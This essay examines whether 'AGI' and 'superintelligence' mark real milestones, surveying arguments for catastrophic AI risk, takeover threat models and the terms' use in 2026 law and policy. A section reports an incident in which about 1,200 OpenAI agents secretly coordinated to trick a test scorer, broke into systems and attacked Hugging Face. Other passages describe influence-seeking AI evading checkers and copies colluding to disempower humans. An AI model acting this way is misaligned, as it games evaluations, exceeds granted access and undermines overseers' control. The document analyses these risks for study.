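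Companies have reasons to claim they have built AGI regardless of the evidence. Their leaders have promised AGI within a few years, and Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that part of the companies' market value rests on those promises. Declaring AGI might attract customers and talented staff, and having to admit failure might burst a bubble. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that little will happen when a company declares AGI. Prominent people called o3 AGI and no economic shock followed, which fits the prediction. But this is weak evidence, because anyone who thought o3 fell well short of AGI would have expected the same.

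A claim that AGI has arrived is more informative if the person making it expects something that a sceptic doesn't. If Cowen and a sceptic agreed about which jobs o3 could do and how quickly employers would adopt it, they would disagree only about the word "AGI". If Cowen expected many more employers to replace staff within two years than the sceptic did, they could check after two years who was right without using the term.

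### Can a vague boundary still matter?

One reply to the essay is that a vague boundary can still separate things that differ. Nobody can name the minute when day becomes night, but night is still darker. We could be sure that no AI system in 2015 was an AGI and that some future system is one, even if we never agreed about the systems in between. GPT-5 scores higher than GPT-4 in *A Definition of AGI*, and that difference is real whether or not anything special happens at 100 per cent.

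Narayanan and Kapoor can accept all this. They call the many definitions of AGI "a symptom, not the disease", so their case doesn't depend on vagueness. They argue that no point in the gradual growth of AI capability matters more than the rest. A society could still draw a line for convenience, as it does with a voting age of 18, even though people don't become wiser on that birthday. The voting age works because it's easy to check someone's age with a birth certificate. A line for AGI would need an equally trustworthy test, and the panel that OpenAI and Microsoft planned never published one.

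The reply is stronger if the vague stretch is short. If AI went from clearly worse than office workers to clearly better in a single year, that year would be an event for schools, courts and tax systems that need five or ten years to adapt, even if its start and end were unclear. If the same change took thirty years, it would be more like the spread of electricity. So whether AGI counts as a milestone depends partly on how fast AI passes through the disputed range compared with how fast institutions can adapt.

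### Is automated AI research a better milestone?

Some people treat AGI as a milestone because they expect it to soon start improving itself and lead to superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this. They think limited money and computing power will slow AI research even if AI does much of it, as will researchers' tendency to crowd around popular ideas and neglect better ones. But they say they could be wrong, that recursive self-improvement might cause "some discontinuities in impact", and that the world needs early warning systems for it. They add that definitions of AGI don't capture this danger, since we might build AGI while still far from recursive self-improvement, or the reverse.

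OpenAI's leaders have moved in this direction too. Altman said in August 2025 that AGI was "not a super useful term". According to The Decoder, he and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, later set a goal of a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. They said they would "define what that means" when the time came, instead of trying to satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI. That makes the goal a poor milestone for now, because OpenAI can choose a definition that it has already met.

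A better milestone would be a threshold like the one Cunningham and colleagues calculated, beyond which AI progress keeps accelerating without any growth in outside inputs. This resembles the Chicago reaction much more closely than AGI does, because people can define it in advance and crossing it changes whether progress slows down or speeds up.

Nobody would notice the crossing as it happened, however. Suppose again that a company's AI systems do all its research and first double its software's efficiency in six months. If each doubling needs 1.9 times as much work as the last, the second takes 5.7 months. If it needs 2.1 times as much, the second takes 6.3 months, a difference that would be hard to detect in real data. By the sixth doubling, the times are 4.6 and 7.7 months, which are easy to tell apart, but more than two and a half years have passed. The Chicago physicists could watch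 their reaction grow in minutes. With AI, an early warning would have to come from the companies' own records.

### What the joint essay concedes

Six months after publishing *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor conceded in a joint essay with the *AI 2027* team in the magazine Asterisk that deploying strong AGI within a decade would refute the normal technology view.

This concession is in tension with the claim that a declaration of AGI has no implications "based on whatever definition". If a company could prove that it had systems able to do virtually everything people can do, faster and more cheaply, the proof would surely matter to every business and government, even before anyone deployed the systems. Narayanan and Kapoor have two answers. First, they don't expect a laboratory to be able to prove this, because they see AGI as a joint property of a system and its environment.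 Second, the concession covers only systems already in use, so it doesn't weaken their argument about slow diffusion.

The concession still gives the dispute a rough date and a description of what would count against one side, which the word AGI alone didn't. Strong AGI in a laboratory might be as hard to recognise as any other kind, but once deployed it would visibly affect prices and payrolls, because employers could get almost any work done faster and more cheaply. The *AI 2027* side doesn't predict a sudden jump either, so both sides could agree that no single day marks the arrival of AGI and still disagree about whether the transition will take a few years or several decades.

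## Does the case for catastrophic AI risk need superintelligence?

Catastrophic AI risk here means the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Some arguments for it assume a machine vastly better than people at nearly everything. Those arguments fail if critics are right that "superintelligence" is incoherent or impossible. Other arguments assume only AI that beats people at a few dangerous tasks, runs in enormous numbers, or does so much of society's work that people can't take that work back.

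### Arguments that need a vast lead

Bostrom's book relies on the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough for one actor to take complete control of the world. In his scenario, an AI behaves well while it is weak, improves itself rapidly, and acts against humans only when nobody can stop it.

This argument depends on a large gap between the AI and every rival, including rivals with AI of their own. Suppose one laboratory is six months ahead of the next. If the capability of AI systems doubles every year, the leader's system is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If it doubles every month, the leader's is 64 times as capable. So the argument depends on very fast progress that continues well past the human level. With a small lead, the AI would face opponents with tools nearly as good as its own, and we would have no particular reason to expect it to win.

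Yudkowsky and Soares need a vast lead too. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they define superintelligence as a mind much more capable than any human at almost every kind of prediction and steering, where steering means choosing actions that bring about a particular outcome. Their argument, which Barnett and colleagues quote at length, goes roughly like this:

1. Current training methods give an AI preferences that its developers can't predict and that almost certainly differ from ours.
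2. If developers keep using such methods, they will build a superintelligence with preferences like these.
3. A superintelligence would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing its preferences.
4. Any such attempt would succeed, so developers couldn't learn from a failed one.
5. So everyone would die.

Premise 1 is about training and could be true of a chatbot. The AI's vast lead over humans matters most in premise 4. If we replace "superintelligence" with "an AI somewhat better than the best human experts", the conclusion no longer follows, because the AI might try and fail, and developers could then change how they train the next one. Even the book's definition doesn't quite support premise 4, since it compares the AI with individuals and not with humanity as a whole.

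Barnett and colleagues expect AI to pass through many intermediate levels of power, and compare this to genetic engineering that makes people smarter in each generation. The enhanced people could eventually defeat everyone else, but we could watch each generation and adjust. Yudkowsky and Soares say slow progress would hardly help, just as it would hardly matter how quickly dragons grew up if you tried to enslave them, because the adults would roast you anyway. Their argument still requires AI to gain a vast lead over humans, but not in a sudden jump.

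### Carlsmith's argument, premise by premise

Carlsmith thinks that very fast progress, an intelligence explosion or a single dominant AI would affect the risk, but that the risk is serious even without them. His argument concerns systems with three properties. They beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, which is his bar for advanced capability. They make plans using a model of the world and carry them out. They also understand, about as well as people do, what would happen if they gained more computing power or if people tried to turn them off. These systems are the "strategic planners" in the table.

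| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Does it need superintelligence? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. By 2070, people will be able to build strategic planners at an affordable cost. | 65% | No |
| 2. There will be strong incentives to build them. | 80% | No |
| 3. It will be much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use. | 40% | No, but greater ability makes flaws easier to hide |
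| 4. Some of them will seek power in ways that together cause over $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | No |
| 5. Some of this will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% | Possibly |
| 6. This will be an existential catastrophe. | 95% | No |

Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, so multiplying the probabilities gives an overall estimate of about 5 per cent. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised this to more than 10 per cent. He calls the numbers unstable, and says that optimistic and pessimistic inputs give a range of about 1 to 40 per cent. He also treats his estimates as a lower bound, since AI systems could seize power without every premise being true.

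Premise 5 is the only one where an appeal to superintelligence is clearly tempting. Causing a trillion dollars of damage, about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, is very different from defeating humanity. Carlsmith accepts that an AI could be far better than the best individual workers and still lose to groups of people with good technology, including AI on their side. Unlike someone who assumes that AI would have a vast lead, he has to address this problem.

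Carlsmith fills the gap with ways people might fail to respond. Companies could keep using systems they know are risky because their competitors do. Developers could train away the bad behaviour they can see without fixing its cause. Many AI systems could also take power collectively, without any one of them dominating the rest. Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees are at the mercy of humans even though no single person or government rules the world.

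The inference therefore still holds without superintelligence, but the estimate may change a lot. The total falls to about 1.3 per cent if you think a modest lead gives premise 5 only a 10 per cent chance, and is about 10 per cent if you think a vast lead is likely and raise premise 5 to 80 per cent.

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) uses a version of the argument that requires even less capability, in which the AI only has to perform many important tasks "at or above human level". This premise is easier to satisfy, but the step from it to human defeat is harder to defend unless the AI has some other advantage.

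### Many copies instead of better minds

One such advantage is numbers. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI with roughly human abilities could defeat humanity. He assumes an AI can do any intellectual task that a remote worker can do, and that training it takes far more computing power than running it. If training uses as much computing power as running one copy for 300 million years, its owner can use the same computers to run 300 million copies for one year.

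Karnofsky uses estimates by the researcher Ajeya Cotra to get several hundred million copies, which is 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population and over 100 times the size of the American armed forces. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, or find ways to run more copies on the same ones. More recently, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei expects fewer but faster copies, with millions of instances each taking in information and acting at 10 to 100 times human speed. Five million instances at 50 times human speed would do as much thinking as 250 million people, so the two estimates are closer than the numbers of copies suggest.

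Karnofsky's essay assumes that the copies would want to defeat us and asks whether they could. His answer depends on nearly all of them coordinating, including those that people were using for protection. If half the copies sided with us, the rest would have no advantage in numbers.

*Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a reply by a self-described non-specialist, questions whether people could manage hundreds of millions of new AI workers arriving within about a year, and whether so many would be useful outside a few sectors. This objection to the size of the population is reasonable, since companies won't pay to run copies that have nothing to do. But the reply accepts that an AI takeover is plausible and says the argument doesn't need such large numbers.

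In Karnofsky's argument, no single AI copy is superintelligent, but Genewein and colleagues would call the whole population of copies superintelligent, and Bostrom might too. The argument no longer requires a mind that we can't understand, but it still requires the AIs together to be much stronger than us. The critics' complaint that intelligence has many dimensions barely weakens this argument, because we know what a human-level worker is and can count them.

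### Losing control without a takeover

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano doesn't expect catastrophe to come from a malicious machine that surprises its makers and quickly takes over. In *What failure looks like*, he describes two slower failures. In one, AI gets better at achieving whatever we can measure, which isn't always what we want. For example, a police force can reduce reported crime by preventing crime or by discouraging people from reporting it. If AI systems try millions of strategies and keep whatever lowers the figure, they may find more ways to discourage reporting. As similar systems run companies and draft laws, human judgement has less and less influence.

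The other failure Christiano describes involves AI systems that seek influence. They do well in training because good behaviour is the best way to gain influence, and developers can't easily tell them from systems that really are well behaved. Society eventually relies on them so much that it couldn't recover if many of them failed together. A war or a big cyberattack might then set off a chain of failures.

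Neither failure requires AI that is better than people at nearly everything. The influence-seekers must be able to outwit whoever is checking them, which is a large but specific advantage. People would probably use other AI systems to do the checking, and Christiano says the same problem could arise in those systems.

A reader of the post objected that people often misread such stories as peaceful. The reader argued that the AI systems must end up controlling the weapons, because human armies could otherwise take back what people had lost. This seems right. Christiano's AI must eventually be more powerful than we are, but it can get that power from the jobs we give it, without a large lead in ability.

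*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, goes further, arguing that ordinary incentives could cause people to permanently lose influence over the systems that run society, even without hostile AI or any single breakthrough. For example, a government that depends on taxes from workers has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. If AI companies paid nearly all the tax, that reason would weaken, even if every machine did exactly what its owner asked.

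This argument requires AI to be good enough and cheap enough to replace people in most of the roles that give them influence. A system that meets the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter might be enough, even if it only slightly outperforms the people it replaces. However, if AI's abilities remained so uneven that every office still needed people to cover its failures, those people would keep some bargaining power.

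The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes an "accumulative" risk, in which no single event has to be enormous. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) explains such risks as smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until a critical event causes a catastrophe. For example, faked videos could destroy a country's trust in the news, repeated fraud could weaken its banks, and automation could leave many people without work. A cyberattack on its power grid might then cause a collapse that the country would have avoided ten years earlier. The AI in this scenario would not need to be smarter than a competent criminal.

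*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption. That assumption is much weaker than superintelligence, and Narayanan and Kapoor share it. The claim that the damage will build up faster than people repair it is harder to support, because societies do recover from shocks, and a long series of small disruptions can also teach people how to cope with later ones.

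### What if people misuse AI?

People could cause a catastrophe with AI that does exactly what they tell it. Suppose a group wants to start a pandemic but lacks the scientific skill. An AI that supplied that skill would raise the risk even if it were useless at everything else. The added risk depends on how much more skilled the AI is than the people using it, not on how it compares with the best scientists. An AI only as good as a competent virologist could help someone who knows no virology.

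This argument has weak points, since the group would still need materials, equipment and time, and a terrible attack might fall far short of ending civilisation. But the critics of superintelligence mostly accept that misuse is a danger. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman say there is a real risk that people will use AI for weapons and repression, although they set it aside to discuss loss of control.

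### The attack on Hugging Face

According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI's agents escaped its control in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI published its findings on 26 August, as did outside investigators from METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety.

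Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report on a total of six days' work at OpenAI's premises. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) says that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be working separately on a test of hacking ability, found a way to exchange messages and used it to help one another cheat. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, where they obtained data and tried to get deeper access. Agents also broke into some of OpenAI's own systems.

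The investigators read the agents' reasoning to find out why they had joined. The most common reason was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so they could trick it. Others joined to get the answers to particular tasks, or access to computers and accounts. None of these motives is a plan to take over the world, and the agents only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

These agents weren't superintelligent in Bostrom's sense, since even OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some tasks that experienced people can do. The attack therefore supports one part of the case without superintelligence. Agents can work together to gain access nobody gave them because it helps with a goal unrelated to power. Carlsmith wrote in 2021 that early agents might escape contained environments, access resources without permission and interfere with how people reward them, and he called such cases "warning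 shots". The agents in this attack did, or tried to do, all three.

The attack is much weaker evidence for his premises about large-scale harm. OpenAI had set the agents a hacking test, so breaking into a computer was close to their assigned work, and an AI that helps with accounts might never try it. The damage was presumably far less than a trillion dollars. We also can't infer from one incident how often such things happen, or whether the agents would have resisted a determined attempt to stop them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants these investigations to examine whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training caused the behaviour.

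In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra, one of the investigators, calls the incident a major warning shot and says it might be the last one we get. Carlsmith's report gives a reason to take that seriously, which is that a more capable agent can better predict which attempts people will notice. Fewer visible incidents could therefore mean either that developers have fixed the problem or that the agents have learned to wait. Observers would need a way to tell these apart, such as reading the agents' reasoning, as the investigators did here.

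### Would people keep the upper hand?

Sceptics think that unless AI systems had a vast lead, people would still have their tools, their institutions and time to respond. Barak and Edelman call far superior performance across many fields a "necessary assumption" for losing control of AI. They accept this assumption for the sake of argument but still doubt that we would lose control.

Barak and Edelman distinguish AI with short-term goals, such as designing a bridge or writing a program, from AI that pursues strategies over years. People fighting a long-term AI would have short-term AI to help them. Barak and Edelman imagine a company with a human chief executive and AI engineers competing against a company run entirely by AI. For people to lose such contests reliably, AI with long-term goals must be far more useful in several important fields than any AI with only short-term goals.

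Barak and Edelman doubt this because extra intelligence seems to help less with long-range plans. Weather forecasts lose their advantage over simple rules of thumb at longer ranges, and they think business and politics are similar. They also cite Swedish army entrance tests, in which future doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, and future heads of companies with at least 250 employees only about 0.85.

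The Swedish data show that companies don't simply promote the people with the highest test scores, but this is weak evidence about machines because everyone tested had a human memory and worked human hours. An AI manager that could read every message in a company each morning would have an advantage that the army's tests didn't measure. A commenter on the essay adds that an AI needs only one long-range plan that works. If each plan had a 2 per cent chance of success, there would be about a 64 per cent chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeded. But this assumes that people learn nothing from the failures, and a failed takeover attempt would probably alarm them.

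Barak and Edelman also argue that it is hard to train AI systems to pursue long-term goals. If each step of a task has a 5 per cent chance of leading to a dead end, a system completes 10 steps 60 per cent of the time but 100 steps less than 1 per cent of the time, so it rarely gets a reward to learn from. They wrote in 2022, when this kind of training had succeeded mainly in games. OpenAI's agents have since worked together for days, which is much longer than Barak and Edelman's examples suggest but still far short of years.

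The Hugging Face attack also makes short-term goals less reassuring. Doing well on a test is a short-term goal, and it led hundreds of agents to attack a company. Barak and Edelman acknowledge that short-term AI can be dangerous, and they could fairly say that these agents would have no reason to go on to conquer the world. But in their picture, people also rely on short-term AI for defense. More than half of the agents in the study joined the attack, so such defenders may not always stay on our side.

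Narayanan and Kapoor rely mainly on limits outside the AI. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they say that controlling AI without giving it the right goals "doesn't even seem particularly hard". OpenAI's failure to contain its agents counts against this. They could reply that the company neglected ordinary precautions. The investigators can't settle whether it did, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards from their investigation.

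Some history also supports the sceptics. Carlsmith notes that nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to build fewer reactors, and that people have refrained from cloning humans. If AI caused a frightening enough accident, governments might agree on bans that seem unthinkable now.

If Amodei's figures are right, an AI could do the equivalent of between ten weeks and almost two years of human thinking in the week a government takes to respond. He adds that the response time of the physical world may slow the AI down, so its advantage should be greatest in activities such as hacking and online persuasion. In persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues' AI seems to have owed most of its lead to speed and volume.

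The period in which AI is only modestly better than people could also be short. *The Problem* argues that AI is unlikely to stay for long at the level of the best human scientists, partly because developers can sometimes give an AI ten times more computing power just by connecting more chips. If so, a catastrophe scenario that starts without superintelligence may soon include it. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect this, but they concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

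Even slow progress might not help if people come to depend on AI. In an interview with the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagines handing over the world's work to 100 billion AI employees. By then, he says, people would have no other way to get the work done, and AIs that didn't want to go back would be doing nearly all of it. Carlsmith makes a similar point with a thought experiment about very clever chimpanzees that would design vaccines and win elections for us if we rewarded them properly. Even if we knew that they might seize power one day, we would find it hard to turn them down during a pandemic.

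Time to respond is useful only if people want to use it. A country could hand its tax offices, courts and power stations to AI over thirty years, and decide each year that stopping would cost too much. Narayanan and Kapoor would say that this is why policy should concentrate on how people use AI, and the argument from dependence gives them another reason to. Kulveit and colleagues also want to moderate AI's influence and strengthen people's. But they think this will take international coordination, comprehensive regulation and new basic research, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect even relatively easy policies to be a "huge challenge in practice".

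## Are the terms useful in law, policy and planning?

Governments that want to reduce these risks must write rules in terms that officials and courts can apply. In September 2026 American politicians put "superintelligence" into a bill, an executive order and an agreement with AI companies. Only the bill has provisions that depend on whether a system is superintelligent.

### A ban needs a definition

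The best-known call for a ban is the *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about the dangers of powerful technologies. It asked for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. The preamble describes AI that could significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, which is close to Bostrom's definition. That was precise enough for a petition, because people who disagreed about borderline cases could still sign the same text.

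On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of the bill, also lists a "corporate death penalty" for companies and a new federal agency that would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. A great deal would therefore depend on how the law defined superintelligence.

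But the definition has appeared in two versions. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes it as AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". In the summary, the AI only has to "match or exceed" people "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or be easy to modify so that it does. A model that beats people in 30 domains out of 100, ties with them in 25 and loses in 45 would fail the first version. It would meet the second, because it matches or exceeds people in 55 domains, which is surely a broad range. The summary's wording is closer to most definitions of AGI, and a prosecutor could argue that models already on sale meet it.

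Neither version specifies which humans the AI has to beat. American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for ordinary people to know what it forbids, so Congress would probably have to settle such details. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* notes that regulators would also have to decide when improvement across many abilities becomes unacceptable.

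A ban on development also has a timing problem. Developers find out what a model can do by testing it after they have at least partly trained it, but a company that wanted to obey the law would need a criterion it could check before training began.

The bill also covers AI that could plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing the US government. This criterion describes the outcome people fear and doesn't depend on a theory of intelligence. But nobody can safely run a full test of whether a system could do this, and the answer depends on the system's access as well as its ability.

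Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would also ban "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Researchers can test for these, but deception would need a narrower description, because any chatbot that can bluff at poker has some capacity to deceive.

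The bill had little chance in a Republican Congress, but Sanders plans to bring it back in January 2027. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that Democrats will control the new Congress and might get help from some sceptical Republicans, although President Trump opposes anything that could slow the industry.

### "Super Intelligence" as a new name for AI

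Six days after Sanders and Casar presented their bill, Trump gave the word a different meaning. His executive order, reprinted in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". For now, the new term covers whatever the old one covers in federal law. *15 U.S.C. § 9401* defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that humans set. This seems to include spam filters and programs that recommend films.

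The order mentions the growing abilities of the most advanced systems but sets no level that a system must reach. Trump explained that the word "artificial" makes intelligence "sound fake". According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, he chose "super" because it was "the best word of all" and the simplest.

The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the order changes no statute and places no obligation on private companies. The order also gave Trump's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of "Super Intelligence" that reflects the abilities of current systems. Only Congress could adopt the definition. The White House doesn't have to publish the proposal, and apparently hadn't done so by early December.

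In late November, Trump said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, would soon require businesses to use the new name. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) notes that a binding rule would probably require a formal process and might violate the constitutional protection of free speech. Neither the White House nor the Commission immediately gave details.

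The change has already caused people to talk past each other. Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that "we will only encourage superintelligence", apparently meaning AI in general. Casar replied that superintelligence could kill countless people, and that Trump wanted to encourage it. They disagree about how much to restrain AI companies, but someone who read only those two statements would think Trump had endorsed building what Casar wants to ban.

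In Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*, lawyers warn of a more mundane risk, that federal terminology may drift away from the language of state laws, international standards and companies' own rules. If Congress banned "superintelligence", it would also have to say that it wasn't using the word as federal agencies do.

On the day he signed the order, Trump and the leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed that companies should monitor their models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor, and make a board committee responsible for the whole process. Despite the accord's title, its commitments apply to every company "training and deploying frontier models", meaning the most advanced ones, so a company can't avoid them by arguing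 that its model isn't superintelligent.

The accord is voluntary, and Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI* reports that it creates no legal duties and specifies no penalties. Arnold & Porter add that a company that signed it and broke its promises might still be sued for deceptive practices. The parties might then argue about what counts as a frontier model or an independent auditor, but they would have no reason to argue about superintelligence.

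### Will people ever agree on what AGI is?

Trump uses "superintelligence" as praise, while Sanders uses it as a warning. The philosopher W. B. Gallie argued in 1956 that some concepts, such as art and democracy, also combine description with judgement. He called them "essentially contested", because competent people can share all the evidence and still disagree about how to apply them. Two people who understand the word "democracy" and know exactly how a country holds its elections might still disagree about whether it's a democracy, because one cares most about majority rule and the other about protecting minorities.

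*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* finds several of these features in "AGI". The term implies an achievement with many parts, people revise its meaning as new cases appear, and rival groups use it knowing that others disagree. The paper doesn't claim a complete fit. Gallie also required the rivals to recognise a shared example, as people who argue about art might all accept Rembrandt's paintings as art. The obvious example of general intelligence is the human mind, but Goldfeder and colleagues deny that human intelligence is general.

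The paper then applies rival definitions to one claim, that current AI is AGI because it beats a well-educated adult at many mental tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, it finds that the claim passes only if AGI means performing well on tasks. The claim fails if AGI means having a human-like range of abilities or learning new skills efficiently. If AGI means doing paid work, the answer is unclear without evidence that AI is replacing workers. The author chose the definitions and did the scoring alone, so other people might get different results. But the exercise shows why someone could know all of a model's test scores and still not know whether to call it AGI.

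Sarma and colleagues think that differing definitions explain only part of the disagreement about when AGI will arrive, since people with similar training who use the same definition and data also reach very different conclusions. Disagreements among people who share a definition should shrink as forecasts come true or fail.

The law can also use words whose meaning stays disputed. Courts have spent centuries deciding what counts as "reasonable" care, and the word works because a judge or jury has the authority to decide each case. The paper therefore examines who wrote a definition of AGI, who gains from it, who decides whether a system meets it, who checks that decision, and who may change the definition. The contract between OpenAI and Microsoft did badly on these questions when OpenAI alone could declare AGI. A federal agency with outside advisers, as Sanders and Casar propose, would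 do better even if its definition were no clearer.

*Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) describes AI companies' definitions of AGI as political instruments. For example, OpenAI's definition emphasizes economically valuable work and Google's emphasizes cognitive tasks, which leads outsiders to measure different things. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, prefers the term "transformative AI" and a test based on hiring. An AI passes the test for a job if an employer hires it without knowing that it's an AI, and transformative AI has arrived when AI can pass for half of all jobs, weighted by money. This is clearer than "AGI", but the company still chose the test, and the one-half threshold is as arbitrary as any other.

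### AGI as a goal for research

Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues raise another objection to the term in their 2025 position paper *Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research*. They argue that aiming at AGI makes it harder for researchers to choose good goals. A shared word can make people seem to agree on a goal when they don't. Researchers also can't design a convincing experiment to measure progress towards something they haven't specified, so the term worsens existing problems with weak evidence.

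Their other objections concern who chooses the goal and why. Deciding which abilities matter involves political and ethical judgements, which people overlook if they treat AGI as a purely technical target. A goal can also become dominant because it attracts money or suits the available technology, whether or not it's the most useful one. Aiming for a system that can do everything lets developers put off deciding what it should do and for whom. People outside the field, such as nurses or teachers, have little say in a goal that AI researchers have already set. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend pursuing several more specific goals at once and involving a wider range of people in choosing them.

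The objection about putting off decisions seems especially strong. A hospital that asks for software that reduces medication errors can compare two products by counting errors, but if it asks for "progress towards AGI", it can't say which product is better for its patients.

However, a vague goal does less harm if people also have specific ones. Cancer is hundreds of different diseases, and "curing cancer" has attracted research money for decades, but regulators approve a drug only for particular patients with a particular disease. It matters whether AI companies and funders also set specific goals or treat a higher score on general tests as enough. The objections also apply less to people who use "superintelligence" to name a danger, because someone can want to avoid an outcome without thinking it's a good target for research.

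### Capabilities, computing power and revenue

In their own safety rules, AI companies mostly avoid both terms and name particular dangerous abilities instead. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" threshold for self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. The date serves the same purpose as the one in Genewein and colleagues' definition of superintelligence. If a model reaches a High threshold, OpenAI has to put safeguards in place before releasing it.

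One of the thresholds in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy concerned models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stronger protections because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached this threshold. Although "significantly" is also vague, the threshold led to a decision because the company knew which ability to test and what it would do if the result was unclear. A safety team wouldn't know either of these things if it asked only whether the model was AGI.

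Frontier AI laws usually use size to decide what they cover instead. California's law, passed in 2025, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have additional duties, such as publishing how they assess catastrophic risks. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers can estimate the number of calculations before training starts, which avoids the timing problem that a ban on superintelligence would face.

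But size is only a rough guide to danger. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations to train today could be matched two years later with about 1.1 × 10²⁵. The later model would be just as capable, but California's threshold would miss it. A revenue threshold could also miss a dangerous model if a small company built it before selling anything.

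### What single thresholds miss

Capability thresholds avoid these problems, but each usually covers a single danger, so a system that is fairly good at everything can stay below all of them. Suppose a criminal plan requires an AI to break into a network, trick an employee and hide the evidence. A specialist system succeeds at the break-in 95 per cent of the time but at each other step only 10 per cent of the time. A generalist succeeds at each step 70 per cent of the time. If success at one step doesn't affect the others, the specialist completes the plan about 1 per cent of the time and the generalist about 34 per cent. A rule that restricts any system scoring above 90 per cent on one ability would apply only to the specialist.

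This is the best practical reason to keep a concept of broad ability. A safety team could check for this plan by testing all three steps together, but it can only do that for plans it has thought of. A system that does well at nearly everything could combine its abilities in ways the team did not anticipate.

Thresholds for dangerous abilities also don't cover the slow loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, which could happen even if no AI ever helped anyone build a weapon. Governments would need to track wages, tax revenue and how many decisions people still make to notice it. A definition of AGI based on paid work directs attention to the right kind of evidence, even if it doesn't provide a clear threshold.

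### Can a vague word help people prepare?

Defenders of the terms can also say that politics often starts with a vague word. In the 1992 climate convention, governments agreed to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate without saying how much warming was dangerous. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, they set the limit at well below 2°C. If they had insisted on a number first, they might never have begun negotiating. "Superintelligence" has similarly brought together people who agree on little else. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the Sanders and Casar bill. The head of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI praised them for taking superintelligence seriously, but he wanted a more measured approach than a ban.

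The comparison has a weak point, because temperature is a single number and broad ability isn't, so negotiators may never find an equivalent of 2°C. People can also unite around the word "superintelligence" only while they mean roughly the same thing by it, and that is harder now that the American government uses it for all AI.

Sarma and colleagues defend AGI forecasts as a tool for scenario planning. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, because it is plausible and would be very serious. Governments could prepare for AGI in the same way, by asking what they would need if it came early. A planner who waits for a precise definition may lose years of preparation.

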